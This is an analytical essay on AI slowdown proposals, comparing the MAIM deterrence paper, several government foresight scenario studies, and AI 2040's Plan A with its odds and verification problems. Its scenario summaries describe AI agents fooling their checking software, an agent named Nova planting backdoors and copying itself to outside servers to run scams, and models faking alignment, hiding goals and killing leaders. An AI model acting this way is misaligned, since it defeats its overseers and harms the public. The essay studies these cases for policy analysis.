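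According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, the paper is by Dan Hendrycks, the center's director; Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in retaliation.

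The trigger in their account is a country's bid for dominance, meaning an attempt to reach superintelligence first and use it to overpower everyone else. Rivals have two reasons to fear such a project. If it succeeds, they may lose their independence. If the country loses control of its AI, they may die along with its own citizens. So they try to sabotage the project before it is finished, and they can escalate by steps:

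1. They spy on the project to find out how advanced it is.
2. They sabotage it covertly, for example by having an insider spoil a training run.
3. They attack it openly with cyberweapons, perhaps through a data centre's power supply or cooling.
4. They strike the data centres physically.

Hendrycks and colleagues think an AI project is easier to sabotage than to protect, and that the threat of sabotage already exists whether or not governments have announced it. A government that expects to lose its data centres has little reason to try for dominance. If the threat deters governments, no attack takes place, and the slowdown consists of projects they decide not to start. If deterrence fails, the sabotage may slow only the victim.

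*Superintelligence Strategy* opposes an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence for the same reason. A huge secure site full of the country's best researchers would be hard to hide, and China would have strong reason to act before the work was done. The deterrent is meant to stop bids for dominance and leave the rest of the industry running. The paper also recommends that countries compete by using AI in their economies and armed forces, and that they keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists.

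### Whether the threat would deter anyone

A nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, provided some of its weapons survive. But a state that wants to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence has to act before the bid succeeds, because afterwards sabotage may be impossible. Its spies and generals therefore have to detect the bid, agree on what it means and stop it in time.

Detection is difficult because the same data centre can serve ordinary customers or run an intelligence explosion. Satellites can see the building, but they can't see a better algorithm. How good the spies must be depends on the size of the prize. Suppose that winning is worth V, that an attack costs the bidder C, and that rivals will detect and stop a bid with probability s. If the bidder gets nothing by holding back, the threat deters it only when

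**s > V / (V + C)**

If V and C are both 10, rivals need just over a 50% chance of stopping the bid. If V rises to 100, they need a chance of more than 91%. A leader who believes Aschenbrenner's claims about superintelligence will put V very high. Rivals can compensate by threatening to do more damage, but then a mistake could start a war.

Even with good spies, a country would have trouble deciding when to attack a rival's AI project. Each new model is only somewhat better than the last, so the rival could reach superintelligence without taking any single step that clearly justified bombing it. An early attack may destroy an ordinary commercial project, but if the intelligence explosion lasts less than a year, waiting for proof may leave too little time to act. A government could announce a red line, such as AI doing more than half of AI research, which Sarma and colleagues propose as a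 point for reassessing plans. But outsiders would have to measure that share inside a secret project.

Governments may also suspect sabotage where there is none. Training runs fail for ordinary reasons, and an engineer who can't find the cause may suspect a foreign spy. The Hugging Face break-in suggests another way a war could start. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese laboratory during a test, officials in Beijing might well mistake it for a government operation and respond with one of their own.

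Hendrycks and colleagues offer partial remedies. They want governments to make the steps of escalation clear in advance, so that a cyberattack doesn't look like the start of a war, and to put data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They also favour more openness about AI projects, including inspections that AI systems could help carry out. A country with nothing to hide would have reason to accept inspectors, who could save it from a mistaken attack. But rivals who trusted each other enough to open their laboratories might also be able to agree on limits directly.

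It is also uncertain how much damage an attacker could do without bombs, as the American cyberattacks in *AI 2027* illustrate. Planners still find sabotage attractive, and a later scenario, *AI 2040*, includes sabotage of China in its Plan B.

### Who notices and who decides

In the two main accounts, intelligence services and security officials notice the threat, and the president or another national leader decides what to do. These officials are well placed to count a rival's chips or discover that someone has stolen a model, but badly placed to notice misalignment, because the evidence of it is inside their own country's AI and takes specialists to interpret. A government could therefore respond quickly to a Chinese advance but slowly to an American model that had begun to deceive its makers.

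In *Situational Awareness*, the six-month delay depends on researchers persuading a director whose job is to build AGI quickly. The director must then persuade a president who has just read an intelligence report about China. A leak like the one in *AI 2027* would be much harder at Aschenbrenner's secure site, because researchers there work under constant monitoring and the precautions against spies stealing the model weights would also stop a worried researcher from taking out a memo.

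Aschenbrenner wants some outside control over the AGI project. He says the Manhattan Project was secret even from Congress and the Vice President, and that the AGI project shouldn't repeat this. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. Senators could use the hearings to ask each candidate what evidence would make them delay a training run, but they would need another way to find out later whether that evidence had appeared.

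## Foresight studies by governments and institutes

Aschenbrenner forecast one future and recommended a policy for it. Officials who plan for AI need to consider several, because a policy that works in one future may fail in another. Foresight studies list factors that could turn out in different ways, combine the possible outcomes, and describe a scenario for each combination worth keeping. A slowdown is one possible outcome, and a study that includes one has to state its cause.

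### From a list of factors to a story

Planners call this method morphological analysis. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, used it between August 2024 and April 2025. Its researchers began with 25 factors and kept nine, each of which either happens or doesn't. One is whether AI agents make AI research at least three times faster. Another is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, sign a binding agreement that restricts the development of models above some threshold. Nine such factors give

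**2⁹ = 512 combinations**

The researchers then looked for pairs and triplets of values that don't fit together. For example, they ruled out an AI arms race without automated AI research, because they thought governments wouldn't treat AI as a national-security priority without such research. That rule fixes two factors and leaves seven free, so it removes 2⁷ = 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. They removed other combinations for being less useful, such as powerful downloadable models without large-scale misuse. They thought that future might well happen, but that policymakers would learn more from one with misuse.

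The agreement is one of the nine factors, but several of its possible causes are not. The researchers considered a public backlash, in which more than 70% of Americans, Europeans and Chinese want to shut down AI progress completely, and a company reaching a danger threshold that should, at least in theory, make it pause. They dropped both because they wanted factors that don't cause one another, and these two matter largely by making an agreement more likely. This avoids double counting, but the 512 combinations include the slowdown but not its trigger, which whoever writes the story has to add later.

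Britain's Government Office for Science used a similar method for *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which updates a set from 2023. The first set was built from five factors with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. The team eliminated incoherent ones until 13 remained, and experts voted for the final five. The new edition uses six factors, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, combines five speeds of progress, two levels of human control over AI and three possible numbers of leading developers, which gives 30 combinations. They chose five scenarios, favouring extreme ones because governments tend to neglect those. They had tried out the scenarios at a workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, held by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office.

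### Slowdowns that nobody chooses

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, turned the Centre for Future Generations' combinations into five scenarios with two endings each.

| Scenario | Does AI development slow? | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Yes, but it speeds up again in one ending | Technical limits and lost funding |
| Big AI | No | None |
| Diplomacy | For some months at most, followed by limits on public releases | An incident, then a company's warning and diplomacy |
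| Arms Race | In one ending, for some military programmes | A nuclear standoff |
| Take-off | In one ending, by 2032 | A wish to reflect once AI has made the world rich |

In Plateau, AI companies start to run short of good training data in late 2025. They train agents by trial and error and use software to check the results, but the agents often learn to fool the software instead of doing the task. Investors lose interest in enormous data centres, and a trade war makes building them more expensive. In early 2027 FrontierAI, the leading company, makes a last attempt with five times as much computing power as any public model has used. In the ending called A Bright Winter, the new agent is only slightly better. AI shares crash, and people spend the next two years learning to use what they already have.

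AI development slows in that ending because developers run out of data. Nobody slows it because it is dangerous, and FrontierAI would go faster if it could, so the slowdown is not a success for caution.

In Plateau's other ending, the same training run succeeds. Policymakers treat it as an isolated success and overlook what it implies. About four months later a second company, OmniAI, has a comparable model and lets anyone download it, with protections against malicious retraining. In December 2027 a research group breaks the protections, and criminals use uncensored copies to attack shops, delivery networks and local governments. In 2028 the United States, the European Union and China respond to the crisis with a hasty ban on openly publishing models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The ban comes too late for the copies already online and doesn't restrict development. By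 mid-2028 companies are selling stronger closed models as protection against the attacks.

A slowdown that nobody chose can end whenever somebody finds a way around the obstacle, and people may not see it coming, whereas a deliberate one ends when the people who imposed it change their minds or somebody evades it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota draw the same distinction in their scenario Precarious Precipice, in which AI in 2030 is a single breakthrough away from AGI and experts can't agree whether progress is slowing down or speeding up. They write that a ban on going further would be hard to maintain but much less precarious than a natural bottleneck. Their slowest scenario, AI Stall, in which AI in 2030 is barely better than in 2026, also doesn't require anyone to decide to slow down. They think it unlikely, and suggest that a worldwide cyber event or another global catastrophe could cause it.

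The British study has two slow scenarios. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because of limits on computing power, model design and data about specialised work. Share prices also fall that year, and developers turn to selling what they already have. In Open Frontier, a geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and makes computing power scarce. Both scenarios score 1 out of 5 for capability, although even a 1 means AI well beyond that of 2026. Open Frontier scores between 1 and 2 on security, compared with 4 for Slow Burn, because downloadable models have nearly caught up with closed ones and attackers are ahead of defenders.

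In Slow Burn, investment cuts hold back safety research as well as AI development. A government that deliberately slowed AI could keep funding safety research, and would probably want to, since finishing that research is the main reason to delay AI. The Government Office for Science adds that slow progress may leave institutions more surprised by a later breakthrough.

### The Nova breach and what follows

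The Diplomacy scenario begins with warnings that alarm only experts. In 2026, the most safety-conscious of the three leading American developers publishes several worrying papers. One describes a deployed model that had begun to seek power and nearly copied itself to an outside server. Policymakers find the results hard to follow, but American, European and Chinese researchers work together more, and in September the United Kingdom and Canada host a summit on AI security.

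Around New Year, FrontierAI gives its newest model to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for testing. The testers find that the model could help someone who bypassed its safeguards make dangerous pathogens much faster, and they ask for more time. FrontierAI's chief executive agrees to delay the release. This small, evidence-driven slowdown happens quietly because one company and one agency can arrange it between themselves. In September 2027, the agency approves the gradual release of FrontierAI's flagship agent, Nova.

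The breach in late 2027 began months earlier, when one copy of Nova built hidden entrances into FrontierAI's internal systems while helping engineers improve the company's cybersecurity. FrontierAI didn't notice. That copy stopped running before it could use the entrances, and later copies had no memory of them. By late 2027, Nova has millions of users, and to serve them FrontierAI also runs it on other companies' less secure servers. There, a user repeatedly tells it to make fast profits trading cryptocurrency. Nova rediscovers one of the entrances and works out that it could pursue this goal better outside FrontierAI's control. It copies itself to rented servers in several countries where the police rarely act on cybercrime.

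The copies share a memory and work without supervision. They promote a new digital coin through thousands of fake accounts, send personalised scam messages, and steal sums small enough to escape fraud checks. FrontierAI misses the early signs, but researchers at a nonprofit eventually recognise Nova's writing style in several scams. FrontierAI, the US military's Cyber Command and the big cloud companies then shut down the rented servers, but the copies have already collected about $140,000.

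| Date | What people do |
|---|---|
| Late 2027 | Senior staff resign from FrontierAI and the testing body, and the president calls on American companies to pause further deployment |
| Early 2028 | At a summit in Washington, countries agree to pool money for alignment research and announce a Global AI Security Institute in London |
| Early 2028 | The European Commission pledges 35% of the computing power in its new AI data centres to safety and security research |
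| Mid-2028 | Work on more capable AI resumes in the United States and China, with tighter security and more alignment research |

Özcan and colleagues call the breach a warning shot, and it is a crisis-driven trigger even though nobody dies. The 2026 paper had already described a model that nearly escaped, but policymakers start to take that research seriously only after the breach, which has victims and a story that anyone can follow.

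The slowdown is modest and lasts some months at most. The president asks only for a pause in deployment, but capability work "resumes" after the summit, so it must have stopped too. The plan for an international inspection agency is vague.

The president's quick response is easier to believe than the summit. Congress didn't act that quickly after the Hugging Face break-in, but the president in the story only makes a request, which doesn't need Congress. The summit requires governments that had put off cooperation for years to agree within a few months.

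In February 2029 a second warning prompts another change of course. EthosAI, the most safety-conscious American company, announces that it can no longer make its newest model safe enough to release. Its monitoring software catches 95% of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help, but a single success could let terrorists make a bioweapon. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tried twenty times would succeed at least once with a probability of

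**1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%**

EthosAI asks the American and Chinese governments to ban models above a certain capability until alignment research catches up. It wants the ban to cover models that companies use only internally, because people could lose control of a model while training it.

Some of the president's advisers fear AI most, largely because of Nova, while others fear China most. He calls his Chinese counterpart on a hotline the two governments set up after the breach. Neither leader will stop research at home, partly because neither could check whether the other had stopped. They agree to stop companies from publicly releasing more capable models, which each side can verify, and to ban open models trained with more than 10²⁷ operations. The agreement addresses EthosAI's fear of terrorists but not its fear of losing control during training. It slows AI development much less than the US–China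 agreement in *AI 2040* does.

Both endings start from this agreement. In Licensed Utopia, companies are soon allowed to run stronger models in a few secure data centres. In October 2029 FrontierAI finds a way to detect deception inside a model, and six months later researchers have a reliable method against scheming. In late 2031 dozens of countries sign a treaty that limits how capable a model companies may build. The countries review the limit every year and can raise it by a large majority, as they do in September 2032.

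In Unstable Pause, the strongest models stop reasoning in readable text, and alignment research falls behind. Outside scientists can't help much because the agreement keeps those models away from them. Barak also worries that secrecy would have this effect. In July 2031 FrontierAI's chief executive urges a new president to reconsider. The president allows a twelve-month trial in sealed government data centres, and China follows within days. Generals on both sides treat the trial as a race.

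### When competition pushes safety aside

In Arms Race, the American president starts a secret government project in 2026 after FrontierAI's model finds unknown flaws in widely used software. As in *Situational Awareness*, a frightening demonstration leads to faster work. China steals American models the next year, and in February 2028 an American cyberattack sets the Chinese project back a month. Projections suggest the United States could have superhuman AI before 2029. In July the Chinese president proposes that both countries pause military AI, and links the offer to China's actions towards Taiwan. The United States refuses because it could not reliably check that China had stopped.

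A month later, in the ending called Hot War, China invades Taiwan. In Multipolar World it blockades the island instead. The United States gives China 72 hours to withdraw, and China threatens to use nuclear weapons unless the Americans halt their secret AI projects. The United States then agrees to pause some military AI programmes if China does the same. The Americans still can't verify a Chinese pause, and all that has changed since July is that refusing now risks nuclear war. Inspectors then move into the main data centres and chip factories. Because companies could disguise military training as ordinary customer use, governments later restrict commercial AI as well.

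A crisis drives this slowdown, but nobody involved is responding to evidence of misalignment. China wants a pause because it is losing, and its leaders might no longer want one if China took the lead.

In *Take-off*, a small team at FrontierAI becomes uneasy in September 2027 because the company's models seem too perfect. The researchers suspect that the models have learned what testers want to see, but the company's lie detectors rely on older models that may have the same fault. Executives dismiss the concern, and researchers who raise it face quiet demotions, poor reviews or a longer wait for security clearance. A whistleblower is smeared, and the government ignores EthosAI when it urges a slowdown in development.

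In one scenario, terrorists use a downloadable Chinese model to design a virus and release it at an international airport in 2029. Intelligence agencies have picked up the signals, airlines cancel flights just in time, and a lockdown stops the outbreak after a few deaths. The public is furious, and governments crack down on laboratories, monitor wastewater for viruses and require ultraviolet disinfection in public buildings. These measures would help against another virus but do not slow AI. By the end of the year, the United States and China have opened factories that can each build tens of thousands of humanoid robots a month.

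In the Loss of Control ending, AI systems that had only pretended to be aligned assassinate dozens of leaders in early 2032. People had more than four years after the first internal doubts, enough time for almost any measure in the story, but nobody with power used it to slow AI. In the other ending, The Cognitive Revolution, people choose to slow progress in 2032 to decide what kind of future they want. Abundance prompts this pause rather than a warning or disaster, so it fits neither main label. It is unclear how freely people choose it, because by then AI systems run the economy and help lead the discussion.

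Nothing slows AI in Big AI. Voters see job losses and fake videos, and the United States moves towards restricting open models, but by mid-2027 three American companies control about 85% of the world market for advanced AI. In one ending, Silicon Blackmail, the companies threaten to leave the European Union if it tightens its data rules, and the Union backs down. American states face similar threats. A government that later found strong evidence of danger would have to act against companies whose services its economy can't do without. In the other ending, The Agent Economy, large protests break out, but some of the protesters depend on the companies' products every day.

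In the British scenario Take-Off, competition also leads developers to neglect safety and organisations to adopt AI in a hurry. From 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at almost every mental task. The United States controls access to them, and China is close behind. The systems have picked up hidden goals during training and now control much of the critical infrastructure. In the two middle scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, progress continues. Allies in Augmented Growth agree on safety standards but struggle to check compliance.

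None of the five British summaries includes a decision to slow AI, partly because the Government Office for Science assumed that the UK government would take no action. It made this assumption so that departments could test their own policies against each scenario, not as a prediction.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe the same pressure inside the industry. In their scenario Rogue ASI, cautious companies that contain their systems or build safer kinds lose to reckless competitors. They write that it is most likely too late to stop an uncontrollable superintelligence once it can outthink humanity, so a useful trigger for a slowdown has to come before one exists. They want governments to prepare a way to halt development of such systems, along with emergency plans that could include destroying a data centre or shutting down the internet.

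The other two scenarios assume that people can control a superintelligence. In Hypercompetition, several companies or countries have one, and nobody is confident enough to attack the others first. In Hyperpower, a single owner uses its AI to undermine everyone else's, which slows only its rivals. Some workshop participants expected a rival to attack before the leader got too far ahead, possibly with nuclear weapons. Participants also thought that people's belief in a superintelligence would matter more than whether it existed, so a company's exaggerated announcement could start a crisis.

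### Who took part and what they thought likely

The Centre for Future Generations consulted its senior fellows and an independent group of experts, and revised the drafts over several rounds. Over 70 experts contributed to the original British scenarios, and officials, academics and people from industry helped with the new ones. The Ottawa workshop had about 30 participants, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They met under the Chatham House Rule, so readers can't tell who held which view.

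None of the studies gives probabilities for its scenarios. The British study treats likelihood as outside its scope, and the Centre for Future Generations says its scenarios are not predictive. Cass-Beggs and da Mota write that ignoring AGI or superintelligence would be irresponsible even if the chance of either in the next five years were only 5%, an illustrative figure. They call human control of superintelligence highly unrealistic on short timelines but include it in two of their five scenarios because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

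The Centre for Future Generations drew on Kokotajlo's 2021 essay and got feedback from the team behind *AI 2027*. The Canadian report lists *AI 2027*, Clymer's story and the Centre's own scenarios as examples of the genre. If the same trigger appears in several of these works, that may be because the authors had read each other's work.

### What comparing the scenarios can test

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* recommends its scenarios for stress-testing policies, and their design suits that purpose. In the Diplomacy scenario, for example, both endings have the same breach, summit and agreement, and differ mainly in whether alignment research succeeds while the strongest models stay off the market. A policymaker who compares them can see that a limit on releases is much more useful if researchers can study the withheld models, and can write that access into the policy.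 A single forecast or cautionary tale seldom allows such a comparison because it has only one version of events.

The same design provides very little evidence about which trigger is likely. A binding international agreement exists in exactly half of the Centre's full set of 512 combinations because the method gives every factor two values. The share would be half whether the real chance of an agreement was 1% or 90%. The shares among the remaining combinations aren't probabilities either, since the researchers removed some combinations for being less relevant. An incident brings governments together in one scenario of five, but this doesn't mean it has a one-in-five chance of doing so.

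The Nova breach has even less support from the method, because no factor on the list required it. Another writer could have started from the same combination of factors and had a public backlash lead to the same summit. To choose between the two, a reader would need evidence about how governments react to incidents, protests and research findings. Cass-Beggs and da Mota offer a little when they argue that politically unacceptable measures can suddenly become acceptable, citing the 2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. All three are crises, but they were picked to illustrate sudden change, so they can't show how often governments act on research findings.

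## AI 2040: Plan A and its negotiated slowdown

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026, fifteen months after *AI 2027*. *Plan A* recommends a slowdown and openly assumes that the people in charge will take the advice. In the scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project post announcing the plan, calls it a recommendation and not a prediction. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that the team assumes the American government does what they recommend. They do try to predict what would follow, including how China would react. They call this method scenario scrutiny. Many policies sound sensible until somebody writes out, year by year, how they would succeed, and the team wanted to test their own plan this way.

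### What leads to the deal

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) gives the fullest account of the text, chapter by chapter. In 2027 AI agents have become a second American workforce, and Congress passes an AI Transparency Act, but the companies keep racing. By 2028 the data centres under construction cost twice the military budget. Most white-collar professionals spend much of their time managing AI agents, and power is concentrating in the president and a handful of technology executives, according to SmarterX.

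AI is therefore the biggest issue in the 2028 presidential election. Reporters keep asking the candidates what they will do about it, and the proposals become increasingly dramatic. AI 2040 doesn't say who wins, only that the winner carries out the plan it recommends. In 2029 the president calls for an end to the "mad race toward superintelligence" and offers to work with other countries on controlling AI, and China agrees.

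Scott Alexander, who rewrote some sections of Plan A but isn't a listed co-author this time, explains the officials' reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Multiple "Mythos moments", presumably named after Anthropic's powerful Mythos model, convince them that AI is getting out of control, while analysts keep insisting that China would gain a dangerous advantage if America slowed down alone. Alexander doesn't describe these moments, but in 2025 he predicted that hacking would be the first AI skill to frighten governments, because AI was improving quickly at writing code and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists.

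### Four other answers to the same situation

The president in AI 2040 has five options, called Plans A, B, C, D and S. There are short versions of the four that AI 2040 doesn't recommend.

Plan D is to race. American companies automate AI research at close to full speed and spend perhaps 1% of their resources on safety. Kokotajlo says this was basically what the companies intended until recently.

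Under Plan C, the leading American company uses some of its lead to work on safety. Kokotajlo puts the current lead over China at about six months, so the company can slow down by only a few months. The president first spends a year talking to company leaders, China and other governments. Britain, France, India, Japan and several other countries push for a deal, but China insists on checking American compliance itself, and the United States won't let Chinese inspectors into its data centres. The leading company then reluctantly pauses, just before AI can do all of the company's research. When competitors catch up, the companies tell the president that they can use 20% of their computing power for safety and still stay comfortably ahead of China. The intelligence explosion then begins.

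Plan B is to sabotage China's AI programme and use the extra time for safety. The president merges the main American projects into one and invites friendly countries to join a coalition. Other governments ask how they can check what the Americans are doing, but get no good answer because foreign inspectors are again ruled out. Cyberattacks lead to physical sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want the threat of sabotage to deter countries from racing, but in Plan B America carries out the sabotage. By 2031 the president must either hand power to the AIs or move closer to war.

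Plan S is to stop frontier AI development for at least several years. Replying to a reader on LessWrong, an AI Futures Project author called it a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A. Another reader suggested destroying the chip factories and the machines that supply them, so that restarting the race would take ten or twenty years of rebuilding. The reply was that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter much more if hardly anyone else had any.

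### How much is crisis and how much is good judgement

All five plans start from the same warnings, so the warnings can't explain why the president chooses Plan A. In Plans B and C, America refuses to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, and no deal is possible, but in Plan A it lets them in. That decision accounts for much of the good judgement that AI 2040 assumes.

In this scenario, the president's need to act is crisis-driven. Sudden demonstrations of what AI can do, its effect on jobs, and the enormous spending on it make AI impossible to ignore in 2028. Evidence of misalignment seems to play a smaller part before the deal. Officials can't rule out a disaster, but no finding about a particular model prompts the decision the way the memo about Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*.

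The same shocks could easily have had the opposite effect. Aschenbrenner expects governments to start racing for superintelligence in response to a model that can hack critical systems. Alexander himself predicted in 2025 that fear of AI hacking would be bad for people who want a pause, because nobody would want China's automated hackers to get ahead. He now describes America in Plan A as wise "by narrative fiat", and that wisdom explains the choice to slow down more than the shocks do.

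### Why China accepts

"AI 2040: Plan A" assumes that Americans are wise, but not that Chinese leaders are unusually generous. In the scenario, Beijing too has been worrying about job losses, social unrest and rogue superintelligence, and it fears what the United States might do to it with a superintelligence. Since China is losing the race, an enforced tie would improve its position.

*Plan A* proposes four principles for the deal: slow down whenever safety requires it, publish almost all AI research, let many companies and countries catch up, and keep progress reversible. Publishing the research gives China the methods it lacks, and the slower pace gives Chinese companies time to use them.

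In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Kokotajlo compares the deal with nuclear arms control, in which the leading power also restrains itself to get an agreement. But nuclear weapons hardly ever endanger the country that owns them, whereas he thinks AI under current conditions will more likely than not turn on its makers, so the leader has a stronger reason to stop. He expects the cooperation to look more like the American alliance with the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials of the two countries were in constant contact despite deep distrust. That alliance formed after Germany had invaded the Soviet Union, however, and nothing as clear as an invasion happens in 2029 in the scenario.

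A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that China could also sign the deal and carry on in secret, because it would gain from slowing America even if the secret project failed. The AI Futures Project puts such a project's chance of achieving victory below 10%, but this doesn't fully answer the reader, who thinks China might cheat without expecting victory. Inspections can't remove the temptation to cheat, so they have to limit how much a cheater can gain.

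### How long the deal takes to work

The first year's measures are crude because they have to work quickly. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other. All new training stops, but people can keep using existing models. By the end of 2029, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of the world's AI computing power.

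Hamamoto reports that 0.001% of the world's computing power in the scenario equals about 2,800 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, so a hidden 1% would be about 2.8 million chips. Alexander, who puts the hidden share at 1.5%, says the authors expect a secret project of that size to need more than a decade to become dangerous. This is one reason their plan calls for finishing the work on alignment within a decade or two.

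If the president proposes the deal in January 2029 and superintelligence would otherwise arrive in July 2030, the two sides have only eighteen months to put the deal in place. Training may stop early in the first year, but neither side can be sure that the other has stopped until the counting is done, in about December. The deal then takes effect six or seven months before superintelligence would have arrived.

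A delay at any stage could use up that margin. Alexander says the devices for monitoring data centres in detail would take one to two years to develop. If nobody started work before the president took office, the devices would be ready between January 2030 and January 2031, possibly after the deadline. Friedman's criticism, discussed below, is partly that much of this work was behind schedule or hadn't begun.

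The default date matters even more. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, used 2030 because it was his median estimate. Kokotajlo's median estimate for fully automating AI research is the end of 2028, and he thinks superintelligence might follow within months or a year. If he is right, AI research would be fully automated before the new president took office, and the same deal would probably come too late.

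The deal could also make a later race faster. Companies go on building data centres during the slowdown, so a government that left the deal would have far more computing power than in 2029. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much would make AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much would make it ten times as fast. With a hundred times the computing power,

**12 months ÷ 10 ≈ 5 weeks**

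so an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year before the deal could take five weeks after it collapsed. The authors therefore want each country to have switches that can destroy the other's new data centres. As a cruder safeguard, America would build its new ones in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. The owner would then destroy the machines before losing them, and both sides would be roughly back where they started.

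### The authors' odds

AI 2040 estimates how likely each plan is and how well it would work if the United States attempted it from early 2029. The two middle columns are estimates by Eli Lifland, who says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. The last column gives the range across five of the six authors. Plan C+ is a stronger version of Plan C, with domestic regulation.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Chance that it happens |
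|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: spend some of the lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |
| S: halt indefinitely | No estimate | No estimate | Counted under "other" |

*AI 2040: Plan A* suggests that the likeliest response to the warnings is to keep racing. If it had been written as a forecast, by choosing the likeliest step each time as *AI 2027* was, it would probably have contained nothing that prompts a slowdown.

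Reports differ on the odds of Plan A. Hamamoto gives 3–15%, taken from the authors' comparison of the plans. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, based on an interview recorded on 27 and 28 July, gives 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it". This looser wording probably explains part of the difference, since it also covers deals that differ somewhat from the scenario.

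According to Lawfare's host, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Kokotajlo raised his probability for Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered Plan D from 30% to 20%. He evidently thought the incident made an unrestrained race much less likely, but a verified deal with China only slightly more likely. He was also encouraged by a petition that a thousand AI company employees signed after the scenario came out. It asked for governments to have the power to slow AI down, and OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed it.

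Even if the countries sign the deal, it may not last. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites the authors' estimate of a roughly 48% chance that it would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. At the top of the authors' range, the chance that Plan A happens and stays intact for ten years is about

**15% × 52% ≈ 8%**

and at the bottom it is under 2%. Kokotajlo also puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt Plan A. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but thinks every alternative is worse.

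### Warnings after the deal

After 2029, the scenario relies much more on evidence. In *AI 2027*, the public learns about Agent-4 only because somebody leaks a memo. Under Plan A, the records of how companies train their models are already public. Kokotajlo gives an example: if a company started developing models whose reasoning people can't read, outside researchers would see this and could argue for stopping it without waiting for a regulator to notice.

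The largest later pause comes in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field and governments stop making it more capable. Alexander explains that guards, monitoring and isolated data centres can probably contain AI at that level, but wouldn't contain a superintelligence. Because the stopping point is planned, the pause doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem, and nobody has to argue over whether an incident is serious enough to justify it.

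Smaller warnings would still cause arguments. A reader on LessWrong answered the plan with a scenario of his own:

- An Indian company publishes a vague paper about training data that makes its model pleasanter to use. Academics notice that the model also seems smarter, and they email the American AI safety institute.
- The institute has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they worry that an ocean data centre is harming fish. By the time it gets anywhere with the Indian regulator, one European and two American companies seem to have copied the method.
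- A month later, tests suggest that models trained this way may be scheming more. The institute takes another month to reach the president, who is busy with a war and a conference about the fish.

Everybody in this story can see the evidence, but nobody is sure what it means or wants a diplomatic fight over it. The reader doubts that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two this way, and would rather restrict chips and factories, which inspectors can count.

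His objection is good, but such delays would do less damage under Plan A. Lifland estimates that there would be one year available in a race and six under Plan A, so a two-month delay would use a sixth of the time in a race but only about 3% under Plan A. Regulators could be slow several times and still have time to respond.

### The objection that the plan assumes its own adoption

Friedman mainly objects that one can't test a policy by assuming the political change that makes it possible. He calls AI 2040's view of politics an "awakening" theory, in which leaders disagree with the plan only because they haven't yet understood AI. For example, the project's FAQ suggests that the Chinese Communist Party will change its position once the stakes become obvious. Friedman replies that Chinese leaders could understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI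 in a consortium that inspects their research and limits their military.

He sees a similar problem in Washington. The terms that attract China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones American politicians would find hardest to accept. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. The president would also need cooperation from Congress, which controls spending, from courts that protect private property, and from the Senate if the deal were a formal treaty. Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and others would want something in return for helping to control the chip supply.

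Whether shared fear is enough depends on how dangerous the leaders think a race would be. Suppose a president counts takeover by AI as worth nothing and assumes that America would win a race. Racing then looks better if

**chance of safety in a race × value of winning > chance of safety under a deal × value of sharing**

On Lifland's figures, a race is 25% safe and a deal is 72% safe, so the president should race only if winning alone is worth nearly three times as much as sharing. A president who thinks a race is 90% safe and a deal 95% safe will race if winning alone is worth just 6% more than sharing.

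An awakening leads to a deal only if it convinces the president that a race would probably end in a loss of control. A demonstration of hacking shows that AI is powerful, which raises the value of winning the race. The scenario's shocks don't obviously convince the president that losing control is likely, so Friedman's objection is stronger than a general complaint about unrealistic politics.

One reader of Astral Codex Ten called it fantasy to assume that the United States would consistently make good decisions. The reader also thought that only a right-wing president with firm support could make the deal, just as only Nixon could have opened relations with China.

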